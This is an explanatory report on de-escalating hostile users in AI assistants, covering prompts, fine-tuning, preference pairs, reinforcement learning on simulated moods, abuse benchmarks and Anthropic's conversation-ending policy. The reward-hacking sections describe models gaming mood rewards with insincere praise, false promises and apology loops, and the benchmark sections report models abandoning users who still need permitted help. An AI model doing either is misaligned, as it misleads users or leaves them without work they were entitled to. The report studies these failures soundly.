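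| Testing limits | Insults or threats attached to a demand | The same answer a polite request would get, with a real alternative | "I can't help you get into her account. I can help you write to her." |
| Bent on abuse | Insults with no task or demand, or after a working fix | Refusing to reciprocate, and one clear limit | "I'll carry on with the script, but not with the insults." |

A frustrated user mainly needs the fault fixed. If the model can't do that, it should say so early and suggest another way to get the result, such as adding up April in a spreadsheet. A warning about her language would probably make her angrier, and the total would still be wrong.

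When a user is testing limits, the model must not reward hostility, because giving in on the fifth demand teaches the user to keep demanding. The guidelines suggest answering a threat vaguely, for example with "Let's not find out", but in text this could read as a threat, so a plain refusal with a reason is safer. The model can borrow wording from motivational interviewing to let the user choose between real options, without arguing about the refusal. A firm refusal needs to include this choice because Seiyad and colleagues warn that aggressive limit-setting on its own may make behaviour worse.

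People who want a reaction should get as little reaction as possible. The guidelines recommend unemotional replies that keep returning to the available options. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, people who tried to troll the calm chatbots quickly got bored. Statements of empathy are less likely to help with these people. Seiyad and colleagues describe hospital incidents in which people with no identifiable medical impairment denied or justified harmful behaviour, and many of these incidents needed a formal safety response. The equivalent for a chat assistant might be to end the conversation, but it can first state a limit once and keep to it.

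The first insult often doesn't show whether a user is frustrated or wants a fight. It makes sense to assume frustration at first. If that assumption is wrong, the model has only wasted one helpful reply, but if it treats a frustrated user as an abuser, it reprimands her for complaining about a fault it caused. The model should change its approach when the user ignores a working fix and sends more insults, not merely when her language gets stronger.

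## Building de-escalation into a model

The easiest way to get a model to answer angry users calmly is to put instructions in its system prompt. Training takes more work and changes the model more deeply, but it can also teach behavior the developer didn't want, such as placating the user.

### Instructions in the system prompt

Sun and colleagues wrote a system prompt based on nonviolent communication. It tells the assistant to keep to observable facts, acknowledge feelings without endorsing blame, offer options instead of orders, and ask for any important missing details before advising. They gave it to small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and each assistant talked to a simulated user for five turns. Three models played the user, one of them the same version of Llama. The choice of model set the user's "resistance" to low, medium or high, because larger models tended to hold on to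 the original quarrel.

A judge model then decided whether the user had escalated, calmed down or stayed the same. It counted rising frustration as escalation, so the measure is broader than hostility. Each combination ran 500 times with an ordinary system prompt and 500 times with the new one. An approximate 95% interval for the fall in escalation is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{500} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{500}}$$

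where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of conversations that escalated without and with the new prompt. The table gives both shares, with the interval for the fall in percentage points in brackets:

| Simulated user | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resistance | 5.4% → 2.8% (0.1 to 5.1) | 3.6% → 1.2% (0.5 to 4.3) | 3.8% → 1.4% (0.4 to 4.4) |
| Medium resistance | 26.0% → 20.0% (0.8 to 11.2) | 34.6% → 31.0% (−2.2 to 9.4) | 18.4% → 17.6% (−4.0 to 5.6) |
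| High resistance | 64.4% → 56.4% (2.0 to 14.0) | 70.0% → 62.0% (2.1 to 13.9) | 83.8% → 76.4% (2.5 to 12.3) |

Sun and colleagues write that the prompt "consistently" reduces escalation. All nine figures did fall, which would happen by chance only about once in 500 tries if the results were independent, but the size of the reduction isn't consistent. For Llama with the most resistant user, the real fall could be from 2 to 14 points, and for Mistral with the medium user, the prompt may have had no effect or slightly increased escalation. A second judge model found no change for Llama with the least resistant user. The uncertainty ranges are probably also too narrow, because many of the 500 opening messages were paraphrases of the same quarrels.

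With the most resistant user, the prompt did more to prevent escalation than to calm the user down. The share of Llama's conversations that escalated fell by 8 points, but the share in which the user calmed down rose by only about 2. The rest ended with the user repeating the same grievances.

The experiment also didn't test a simpler instruction, such as "stay calm and be brief", so it can't show that nonviolent communication itself helped.

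A bigger problem for a developer is that these users were mostly angry with someone else. In one scenario, a manager complains about an employee who missed a deadline. The assistant has no mistake of its own to fix, so talking about feelings and options is a reasonable way to help. The user with the wrong April total is angry at the assistant, which has to judge whether the total is right before it can fix the script. The prompt's rule that the assistant's role is "not to judge who is right" would suit her badly.

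A prompt for that situation could be shorter, though nobody has tested this one: "If the user reports a fault, check for it before you reply. If you find it, describe it in one sentence and send the fix. If you can't find it, say so and ask for the one fact you need. Apologise once at most, and don't comment on the user's tone."

Instructions are not enough for some models. Soligo and colleagues told Gemma at the start of its puzzles that it was naturally calm, and added encouragement to every rejection. Its average frustration score over three turns fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or more. Models outside the Gemma and Gemini families stayed below that rate even without the encouragement.

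### Training on calm replies to blunt users

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example replies, and an obvious approach is to collect warm ones. But Cheung and Yang cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training on warm replies raised sycophancy by eleven percentage points and made models less accurate. Those replies had been rewritten under instructions to use the tone of a closest friend and leave every fact unchanged. So a model can apparently learn to give way to users from examples whose content is correct.

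One possible reason is that the assistant in such examples is nearly always both warm and agreeable, so the model learns the two traits together. To try to separate them, Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite the user's messages in ordinary conversations to be blunt, sceptical and hard to win over, without changing the request. It then rewrote the assistant's replies to be warm and calming.

They trained four small models on this data and compared them with models trained on two other versions of the same conversations. One had only warmer replies, and the other had only blunter users. They then sent each model 300 harmful requests and counted how many it didn't refuse:

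| Training data | SmolLM3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38% | 96% | 40% | 61% |
| Warm replies only | 52% | 56% | 49% | 36% |
| Blunt users only | 18% | 22% | 36% | 32% |
| Blunt users and calming replies | 42% | 28% | 41% | 27% |

The blunt users account for most of the gain in safety. Training on them with the original replies gave the lowest rate on three of the four models, but made two of the models slightly colder. Adding the calming replies made every model warmer than it was before training, but reduced safety somewhat, especially on SmolLM3, where the rate rose from 18% to 42%. The loss of safety was smaller than with warm replies alone.

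On SmolLM3 and Qwen, the rate was slightly higher with the full method than with no extra training, so Cheung and Yang's figures don't quite support their claim that the method improved safety on all four models. In a second safety test, Qwen did worse with the full method than with warm replies alone. The full method's advantage over warm replies was clearer when they repeated the experiment with mental health conversations, where it did better on both tests for all four models.

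The refusal count is a particular concern here because software treated any reply containing one of about 30 phrases, including "I'm sorry", as a refusal. A model that has learned to apologise more could therefore look safer without being safer. In one printed example, the trained model answers a plainly harmful request with "I'm really sorry" and says it isn't sure what the user means. In another, a user asks five increasingly risky questions about a security tool. The model never gives the dangerous details, but it opens every answer with the same sentence about what the tool is. That answers the first question, but the model keeps repeating the same general overview instead of addressing the later ones. An angry customer would have good reason to get angrier if answered this way.

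Cheung and Yang didn't test their models for sycophancy or measure whether users calmed down, so their method is a promising way to write training data but hasn't been shown to de-escalate. The blunt user is the part most worth copying, because a model trained only on conversations with pleasant users gets no practice at being kind to someone it can't please.

### Training on pairs of replies

A preference pair also shows the model what to avoid. Soligo and colleagues used pairs to reduce Gemma's distress, which probably came from its post-training. They collected calm replies to the impossible puzzles by encouraging Gemma as described above, kept the conversations that scored 0 or 1 on every turn, and deleted the encouragement. They then paired 280 of Gemma's frustrated replies with calm replies to the same puzzles at the same point in the conversation.

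The training method was direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without building a separate reward model. For each pair, it calculates

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\Delta_{\text{calm}} - \Delta_{\text{frustrated}})}}$$

and adjusts the model to push $P$ towards 1. $\Delta$ is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the model now finds a reply than it did before training. At the start both are zero, so $P$ is 50%. Soligo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If the calm reply becomes ten times as likely and the frustrated one a tenth as likely, the difference is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, and $P$ rises to 61%.

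The share of replies that scored 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, averaged over all the tests. The pairs contained only number puzzles, but the improvement carried over to factual questions, ordinary requests and sarcastic or aggressive users. Gemma did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding.

Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies didn't work. A second version, in which the model played a teacher who enjoys explaining why puzzles are impossible, made Gemma slightly more emotional. Replies to users with varied tones averaged 447 words before training, 836 after the first version, 1,074 after the second, and 433 after preference training. Soligo and colleagues suggest that longer replies gave Gemma more room to express emotion. Preference training may also have helped because it pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one, which makes the relevant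 difference clearer than calm examples alone do. But supervised training also used a higher learning rate and went through the data twice instead of once, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in results came from the method.

Preference training did little to calm Gemma once it was already distressed. The researchers took some of its most distraught replies, cut off the last 200 tokens (short pieces of text) and asked the trained model to finish them. It stayed highly distressed in 38% of its continuations, about as often as the base model. Finishing a distraught reply calmly is harder than starting a new one, but the result suggests that training won't always calm a model when the conversation already contains several desperate apologies. A developer could also remove those apologies from the history before the next turn, since Gemma was much less distressed when the history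 didn't include its earlier reactions.

There is some evidence that the training did more than teach Gemma to hide distress. Signs of emotion in the model's internal activity also fell, even while it processed highly frustrated text. Changing only the later layers, which are closest to the model's output, didn't work.

However, the calm replies are poor examples of how to respond when a script is faulty. One apologises for a wrong answer with "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase", yet has a frustration score of 0 because the scale measured distress, so a cheerful apology could pass. The puzzles also had no solution, so no reply could earn credit for fixing anything. After training, Gemma answered another rejection with "You are relentless, and I appreciate that!" and kept trying. A user with a wrong April total might find that as annoying as the grovelling.

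### Rewarding a simulated user's change of mood

Preference pairs usually compare single replies, but de-escalation takes several turns. Reinforcement learning can train a model on whole conversations. The model talks to a simulated user, receives a reward based on the user's simulated emotions, and becomes more likely to write the kinds of replies that led to high rewards.

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user's final mood, scored from 0 to 100, as the reward. The simulated users were upset about things like exams or family conflicts, not angry at the assistant. After training, a small Qwen model's score on a test with the same kind of user rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of much larger models of the time.

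The model learned to praise and empathise. Its use of what the researchers call deep empathy rose about eightfold, while advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues consider this a success and call advice and analysis "low-effort shortcuts". That may be right for a user who wants comfort, but a user whose script gives the wrong total mainly needs help analysing the problem.

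They also argue that the model didn't cheat, because its replies didn't simply get longer. But the model could also cheat by raising the simulated user's mood with short, insincere praise.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to the problem of hostile users. Its 2,222 scenarios include two relevant kinds. In "defence" scenarios, the user presses the model to do something it shouldn't, such as refund a purchase after the deadline. In "repair" scenarios, the model plays someone who has made a mistake and has to rebuild trust. The simulated user updates its anger and trust scores, each from 0 to 100, after every reply.

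Each scenario sets a realistic target for both. If the user moves towards the target, the score on each scale is

$$f = \frac{\text{final} - \text{start}}{\text{target} - \text{start}}$$

up to a maximum of 1. If the user moves the other way, the score is negative, down to −1. The reward is the average of the two scores. Suppose anger starts at 80 with a target of 50 and ends at 65, which scores 0.5. Trust starts at 10 and reaches its target of 40, which scores 1, so the reward is 0.75. The maximum is a useful safeguard, because a model earns nothing extra for pleasing a user beyond the target. Wang and colleagues' reward keeps rising until the user is delighted.

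Zhu and colleagues first tested 15 existing models. All scored below zero in the defence scenarios, meaning the simulated users were on average worse off at the end. Some models repeated the rule, and others wrote long, polite replies that didn't address the complaint.

A single reward at the end doesn't show which turn helped. For training, the researchers therefore ran each scenario eight times and gave every turn its own credit:

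$$A_t = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} + \alpha\,(p_t - \bar{p})$$

The first part compares the conversation's reward $r$ with the average $\mu$ of the eight attempts, where $\sigma$ is their spread. In the second, $p_t$ is how much turn $t$ reduced the user's anger and raised their trust, $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_t$ over the conversation, and $\alpha$ sets this part's weight. A calming third turn gets more credit than an irritating fourth one, even if the conversation ends badly. On a scale where 100 means reaching every target, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from −22.4 to +22.4 with the second part, but only to −4.9 without it.

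In repair scenarios, the model's score rose from −35.9 to +15.6. In defence scenarios, it rose from −21.4 to +0.2, so users who were firmly refused ended roughly as they began. With a different model playing the users, the average after training was +16.6, so some of the gain was specific to the simulator used in training. Training took about 29 hours on eight data-centre chips and roughly 256,000 calls to the simulator, far more than writing a prompt or training on 280 pairs requires.

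### How a model can earn the reward without helping

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats sycophancy as an example, because reward models learn to score signs of agreement. Using a simulated user's mood as a reward can cause the same problem, since training reinforces praise if praise makes the user less angry.

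Related projects have run into reward hacking. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to write lifelike conversation, using a small language model as the judge. The model drifted into long replies, repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. The same tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, which was too expensive to use in training. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic chat, a reward model that gave each reply a single number led to severe reward hacking. Comparing each reply with a reference answer and marking it pass or fail made training more robust.

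Zhu and colleagues tried to make their simulated user harder to placate. They instructed it, when angry, to give little credit for vague niceties, respond less to a tactic the model repeats, and calm down only for something specific to the complaint. This probably helps, but a stricter simulator can be harder to learn from. When Wang and colleagues trained with a more demanding simulated user, their best model's score fell from 79.2 to 66.4, perhaps because the user gave too little positive feedback when the model did something right.

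Specific replies can also contain promises the model may be unable to keep. In one of the refund scenarios, a customer wants his money back 35 days after a purchase, although the limit is 14 days. The untrained model repeats the rule until the customer is furious. The trained model asks what went wrong, then promises to log a request for the missing feature and to credit the customer for the wasted time. The simulated customer accepts. But the conversation is only text, and the reward doesn't check whether the model can log a request or is allowed to give a credit. If not, a real customer could come back angrier after discovering that the promises were broken.

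The spending script shows how this could produce apology loops. These scores are invented:

| Reply to the insult | Mood reward | Mood reward, only if the script works |
|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation, working script | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Warm apology and praise, faulty script | 0.7 | 0 |
| Plain explanation, faulty script | 0.2 | 0 |
| Admits it can't find the fault and asks a question | 0.3 | 0 |

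The simulated user can't run the script, so she believes the warm apology and cheers up. A reward for mood alone teaches the model to apologise and praise her. Testing the script removes that incentive, but an honest admission of failure still scores no better than a false claim of success. The developer should give the admission a small reward of its own. Capping the mood reward, as Zhu and colleagues do, also makes sense, because the model then can't earn more by adding praise to a working script. Better still, software could run each script and show the simulated user the April total, so that her reaction depends on whether the fault is fixed.

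*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) has the model write several replies at the same point in a conversation and rewards each one by how much better the user feels after it than after the others. A reply then gets no credit for calming someone who would have calmed down anyway. But the comparison uses only the user's next message, so a reply can earn a high reward by making a false promise that the user still believes.

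*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty when a reply's emotional tone is too close to the user's:

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} - 0.1 \times \max(0,\ \text{similarity} - 0.3)$$

This penalty targets mirroring directly, but its settings are theoretical. It could also penalise a reply such as "You're right, April was still wrong", which is negative in tone like the complaint, but not "Great catch, let's sort this out!" The penalty could therefore push the model towards cheerfulness when the user wants it to admit a fault.

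### A preference pair for the spending script

If a prompt isn't enough, preference pairs are probably the best next step for most developers, because a few hundred changed Gemma's behavior and a developer can check every one. Here is a pair for the user's fourth message, in which she calls the model useless. The script uses pandas, a Python library that reads ambiguous dates with the month first unless the programmer changes the setting.

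| | Reply |
|---|---|
| **Preferred** | "You're right, April was still wrong. The script read 03/04 as 4 March, but your bank means 3 April. This line corrects it: `pd.to_datetime(df["Date"], dayfirst=True)`" |
| **Rejected** | "You're absolutely right, and I'm so sorry. You've been incredibly patient and you deserve better. I've now corrected the dates: `pd.to_datetime(df["Date"])`" |

The rejected reply sounds kinder, but its code still puts the month first. Software should therefore run the code from both replies on a file with a known April total before anyone labels the pair. The developer can get realistic candidates by having the model answer each complaint several times, much as Soligo and colleagues used Gemma to generate both replies in each of their pairs.

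One kind of pair isn't enough. The preferred reply here is also shorter and contains no apology, and a model trained only on pairs like it might learn to be brief and never apologise, while its code stayed as bad as before. Other pairs should change one thing at a time, and each can guard against a particular failure:

| Failure to watch for | Pair that trains against it |
|---|---|
| Apologising instead of fixing | The same wording twice, with a working script preferred to a faulty one |
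| Giving way to an angry user who is wrong | Keeping a correct total and showing how it adds up, preferred to changing it |
| Promising what it can't do | Saying what it can do now, preferred to claiming that it has alerted a support team |
| Hiding behind a safe answer | Answering the latest question, preferred to politely repeating an earlier answer |
| Scolding | A working fix alone, preferred to the same fix with a remark about her language |
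| Failing to recover | A calm reply after several desperate apologies, preferred to another apology |

Some pairs should also have a civil user who reports the same fault. Otherwise the model might do its most careful work only for people who insult it, which would reward the insults.

The developer should repeat the checks after any later training, even on an unrelated subject. Ye and colleagues found that training a small model on about 150 everyday questions and answers, none of them about distress, made it respond to criticism with repeated apologies. Across the behaviours they studied, 72% of their datasets had the intended side effect in all five other models they tried. The effects were often modest, and the researchers tested only single replies. But a bank that trained its calm assistant on a few hundred questions about mortgages could bring the apologies back even if its training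 data contained none.

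## Deciding when a model should set a limit or leave

When the insults continue, a model has four broad options. It can carry on with the task without commenting on them. It can carry on and state a limit, for example "I'll fix the script, but please drop the insults." It can pause work and tell the user how to resume. Or it can end the conversation for good.

A model can leave a conversation only if the software closes the chat. If the model just writes that it is leaving, the user can send another message and the model will answer it.

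### What eight models did under sustained abuse

Guey and colleagues designed their benchmark so that the task itself never gave the model a reason to refuse. They wrote eight scripts, two each for coding, factual questions, planning and writing, in both English and Chinese. Each script opens with a neutral request. Over the next four turns, the user becomes frustrated, insults the model, abuses it personally and then keeps up the abuse. Every model went through each script three times in each language, which makes 48 conversations. The table counts what a majority of three judge models found in the 48 final replies:

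| Model | Leaves for good | Steps back, but not for good | Offers further help | Visible work on the task | Objects to the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
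| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |

A single refusal score would hide most of this, and the ranking would depend on what the score counted:

| What counts as refusing | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving for good | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Stepping back in any way | 42 | 36 | 14 |
| No visible work on the task | 41 | 42 | 4 |

Claude Fable 5 ties for the lowest score of all eight models on the first count and has the highest on the second. On the third it is almost level with Gemini, but a user would notice the difference between the two. A user who reads Claude's "I can help when you are ready" knows that another message may get her the script. One of Gemini's typical endings was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", which gives her no reason to try again. Gemini also never objected to the user's tone, so the user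 wouldn't learn what to change.

A model can state a limit and keep working on the task. Grok 4.5 objected to the user's tone in 36 of its 48 replies and worked on the task in 44, so at least 32 replies did both. At least 26 of GPT-5.5's replies also did both. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, stepped back in 31 replies and worked on the task in only 8, so at least 9 of its replies did neither.

The low counts for work don't always mean that a model failed the user. The judges saw only the user's last message and the reply to it. If the model had already finished the task, or the last message contained only abuse, there may have been nothing left to do. The judges also didn't check whether the work belonged to the original task.

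The comparison with human labels for 872 replies from six of the models showed that the counts for leaving are more reliable than those for stepping back. Two other people labelled the last two replies in every conversation with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for leaving and 0.69 for stepping back, so people also find stepping back harder to recognise. With 48 replies, the 95% interval for Gemini's rate of leaving runs from about 36% to 64%, and a model that never left could still have a true rate of up to 7%. Gemini had the highest rate of leaving whichever script the researchers removed.

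A shorter test would have missed nearly all of these departures. None of the eight models left for good in the first three turns. They did so in 4 of 384 replies on the fourth turn and 62 of 384 on the fifth. The increase could come from the growing history of abuse or from the harsher last message, and the test design can't separate the two. Language made little difference overall, with departures in 30 of 192 English replies and 32 of 192 Chinese replies.

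In four conversations, a model said on the fourth turn that it was leaving, and the researchers sent the fifth message anyway. In three of the four, the model's next reply no longer said that it was leaving for good. A developer who wants a limit to hold therefore can't rely on the model's announcement alone.

### What developers have decided

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Claude may do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks it to end the chat. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

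After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't add messages to it but can start a new one at once. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so long pieces of work aren't lost. The new branch keeps only the turns before the edited message, so later insults and failed apologies no longer influence Claude's replies. Microsoft's limit of five turns had the same effect, but it applied to every Bing user rather than to a single conversation.

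Anthropic developed the conversation-ending feature mainly because of model welfare, the possibility that a model's experiences, if it has any, matter for its own sake. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. Anthropic's examples include requests for sexual content involving minors and for help with terrorism. The tests are better evidence that the model is averse to such requests than that insults like "you're useless" harm it.

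In October 2026 Anthropic also made a rule for users. Its *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", a change announced in the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) and in effect since 12 November. The company told CBS News that the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel with "no discernible purpose" (*Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*). *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and testing. The user with the wrong April total is well within the rules.

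Ending the conversation remains the main way to enforce the rule. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) points out that the new wording doesn't mention bans. But Anthropic reserves the power to warn, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking any part of the policy. *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the company hasn't confirmed whether it would ban people for cruelty to Claude, and has set no precise threshold.

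The policy also applies to people who use other companies' products built on Claude, but Tech Times UK describes the conversation-ending feature as covering Claude.ai and Claude Code. A bank with its own Claude-based assistant would probably have to write the software that closes a chat and decide when to use it.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, generally favours good judgement over strict rules. In keeping with this, Anthropic hasn't given Claude a fixed number of insults to tolerate. A model that uses judgement can take account of a failed script or a user's distress, which a count of insults leaves out, but its behaviour is harder for users to predict.

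In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to follow instructions from users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer partial answer. On that principle, a model should still answer a harmless request that comes with an insult. GPT-5.5 mostly did so in the abuse benchmark, but GPT-5.6 Sol left the conversation for good in nearly a third of its final replies. A developer therefore has to test each new model, even if its written principles haven't changed. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, so its current guidance may differ.

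### The case for staying and the case for leaving

A user who insults the model may still need what she asked for. If the model leaves before correcting its own mistake, she has to deal with it. One could argue that needing help doesn't entitle anyone to abuse the helper, and that a bank clerk, for example, may walk away from a customer who screams at him. But the clerk is justified in leaving because the abuse harms him, and whether abuse can harm a model is disputed. The decision also depends on whether the user can get help elsewhere. Opening another chat takes seconds, but a customer locked out of her bank's only support channel may have no alternative.

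A model can avoid rewarding hostility without leaving the conversation. Some people worry that continuing to work rewards abuse, but a user gains nothing from an insult if the model gives only the answer a polite user would have received.

A related concern is that people who can abuse a machine without any response will come to treat abuse as normal. Stating a limit partly addresses this concern, because it shows the user that the model doesn't treat the insults as ordinary conversation. There isn't yet enough evidence that leaving improves how people behave elsewhere. *Taming Toxic Talk* found that even conversations designed to make people reflect had no measurable effect on their later comments to others.

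The welfare argument doesn't depend on believing that Claude is conscious. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain about this and presents the ability to leave as a precaution that takes little effort, in case model welfare is possible. Goa notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, and Pope Leo XIV both reject the idea that AI could be conscious. He also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 generated an estimate of 15–20% for its own chance of being conscious. That figure is poor evidence for either side, because training shapes what a model writes about itself.

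Even an easy precaution draws objections. Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026) summarises critics who think the rule treats software as a person, encourages unhealthy attachment to it, and restricts how customers use a product they have paid for. The worry about attachment has some merit, since a chatbot that appears hurt may make a lonely user more attached. A developer can reduce this risk by having the model state the limit plainly, without acting hurt. The objection about payment is stronger against a ban than against closing one conversation, because a customer can open another chat after one is closed but loses the service when banned.

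The negative emotion in recent Claude models' text during real use came almost entirely from failed tasks, so even someone who takes model welfare seriously might not address insults first. Nobody knows whether such text reflects anything that matters morally. If it does, helping the model recognise when a task can't be done might do more good than letting it leave rude conversations.

Mistaking bluntness for abuse could affect many people, because blunt conversations with Claude far outnumber rude ones. If a system mistook 1% of the blunt conversations for abuse, it would wrongly flag nearly as many conversations as there are rude ones. People in distress are at particular risk of being misjudged, because they may swear at whatever is in front of them. Anthropic's exception for imminent danger helps only if Claude recognises the danger, and a distressed person may never mention it.

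Nobody has shown whether leaving calms users or provokes them. Guey and colleagues used scripted users who couldn't react, and Goa writes that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations. Refusals tend to precede more hostile messages, but that association doesn't show how users would respond if the model left. Leaving may work on someone who wants a reaction, since he doesn't get one. It could easily make a user who is frustrated by a wrong total angrier, because the chat closed before the error was fixed. In either case, the developer's records will show no further insults in that chat because the user can't send any, so the user's next conversation would be more informative.

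A simple comparison shows what these disagreements come down to. Let $p$ be the chance that the user wants only to abuse the model, $B$ the benefit of leaving such a user, and $C$ the harm of leaving someone who still needs help. Leaving is better when $pB > (1-p)C$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the model should be more than 90% sure before it leaves. An easy way back, such as a new-chat button, might cut the harm to three times the benefit, lowering the threshold to 75%. People who give weight to model welfare will set $B$ higher and accept earlier departures, while those who think a model can't be harmed and see little other benefit in leaving will set it close to zero and hardly ever accept one. Developers can't measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why an easy way back matters so much and why a model should be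 slowest to leave when the user might be in danger.

### A procedure and three cases

The following order gives the most weight to the user's need for help. It is a proposal based on these arguments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Look for danger. If anything suggests that the user or someone else may come to harm, stay and respond to that first, whatever the language.
2. If a polite user would get help with this message, give the same help now. That might be a fix, a question about a missing fact, or an admission that the model can't solve the problem. Refuse a harmful request as usual, without treating the refusal as a reason to leave.
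3. Don't comment on the user's tone while the model's own mistake remains uncorrected. If the insults continue after a working answer, state one limit alongside any help the user still wants.
4. If the next messages contain only abuse, pause. Tell the user in one line what the model will respond to, and resume at the first real request without asking for an apology.
5. End the conversation only if the abuse continues through the pause and the user can start again or reach a person. Explain how.

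Someone who gives more weight to model welfare could let the model end the conversation sooner after setting a limit, or apply the same steps to a user who mixes extreme abuse with real requests. In either case, the check for danger should come first.

In the example of the wrong spending total, nothing suggests danger and the task is clear, so the model fixes the script and doesn't mention the insult. If the user then pastes only half of the new script, gets an error message and insults the model again, the model still shouldn't set a limit. To her, the script has failed again, and the useful reply is to tell her that the last six lines are missing.

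**Abuse after the work is done.** A man asks for edits to a job application letter and writes that the new version is fine. He then sends several messages about how worthless the model is and how much he would enjoy deleting it. The model could reply, "The letter is ready to send. I'll make more changes if you want them, but I won't respond to the insults." This also gives him a chance to explain if he is testing the model or writing fiction, both of which Anthropic allows. If he sends more abuse, the model only asks, "Which part of the letter would you like to change?" If he asks for a shorter second paragraph, the model shortens it. If he continues the abuse, the model can end the chat. He would lose very little, because he has his letter and can open a new conversation.

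**Insults from someone in distress.** A woman wants help with a letter to a debt collector. She swears at the model throughout, calls it as useless as everyone else, and then writes that nobody would notice if she were gone. Her last remark could be a sign of suicidal thoughts, so the model shouldn't apply a rule that might end the conversation because of the number of insults. Anthropic wants Claude to meet such thoughts with care and point people towards helplines, professionals, or friends and family. The model should ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide, tell her how to reach someone now, and make clear that it will still help with the letter. It shouldn't mention the swearing. Her message doesn't show that she is in immediate danger, but the model should stay even if it thinks the risk is small, because leaving her could do far more harm than reading more insults.

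## Testing whether de-escalation works

Suppose a developer has trained its assistant on the preference pairs for the spending script and wants to compare the new version with the old one. The developer should give both versions the same conversations, settings and system prompt, and hide from the judges which version wrote each reply. It should also decide what would count as a failure before looking at any results, so that it can't just pick whichever measure improved.

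### What to measure

A calmer conversation can come from a better assistant, but also from one that gives in or leaves. These invented results show the difference:

| Version | Hostile replies by the model | Users hostile at the end | Users with a working script | Correct totals abandoned under pressure | Conversations the model left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 2% |
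| New, gives in | 0% | 12% | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| New, leaves early | 0% | 8% | 35% | 8% | 40% |
| New, fixes the fault | 1% | 15% | 75% | 6% | 2% |

A developer who measured only hostility would choose the version that ends conversations early, because many of its angry users can't send another message.

Users who stop writing distort the results in a similar way. Suppose 30 of 100 users would send an insult next, and a change makes 20 of those 30 close the window instead. The share of hostile messages falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of 80), although nobody has calmed down. The developer should therefore divide by everyone who entered the test, and report separately how many left and whether they had a working script. A good main measure is the share of users who finish with a working answer and no hostility in their last message. Also scoring the user's next message shows whether a reply helped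 immediately, but a false promise can calm someone for one turn too.

To measure task success, the tester can run the script and compare its April total with the correct one, but many tasks are harder to check. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people played customers of an airline and a shop. They rated 71% of the conversations that failed an automatic check as successful, and a third of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. The check may be too strict, but customers also can't always see whether the assistant did what it promised, so both the automatic result and the customer's rating are worth reporting.

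To measure accuracy under pressure, the tester needs to know the correct answer. A model that changes its answer after an insult may be correcting a mistake or abandoning a correct total, and a single rate of changed answers mixes the two, as Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They also rerun each conversation without the user's objection, because a model may change its answer just because someone asks again:

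$$\text{effect} = P(\text{changed} \mid \text{objection}) - P(\text{changed} \mid \text{objection deleted})$$

If a model abandons 12% of its correct totals after the user says "That's wrong, you idiot" and 5% when the user only asks again, the objection accounts for 7 of those 12 percentage points.

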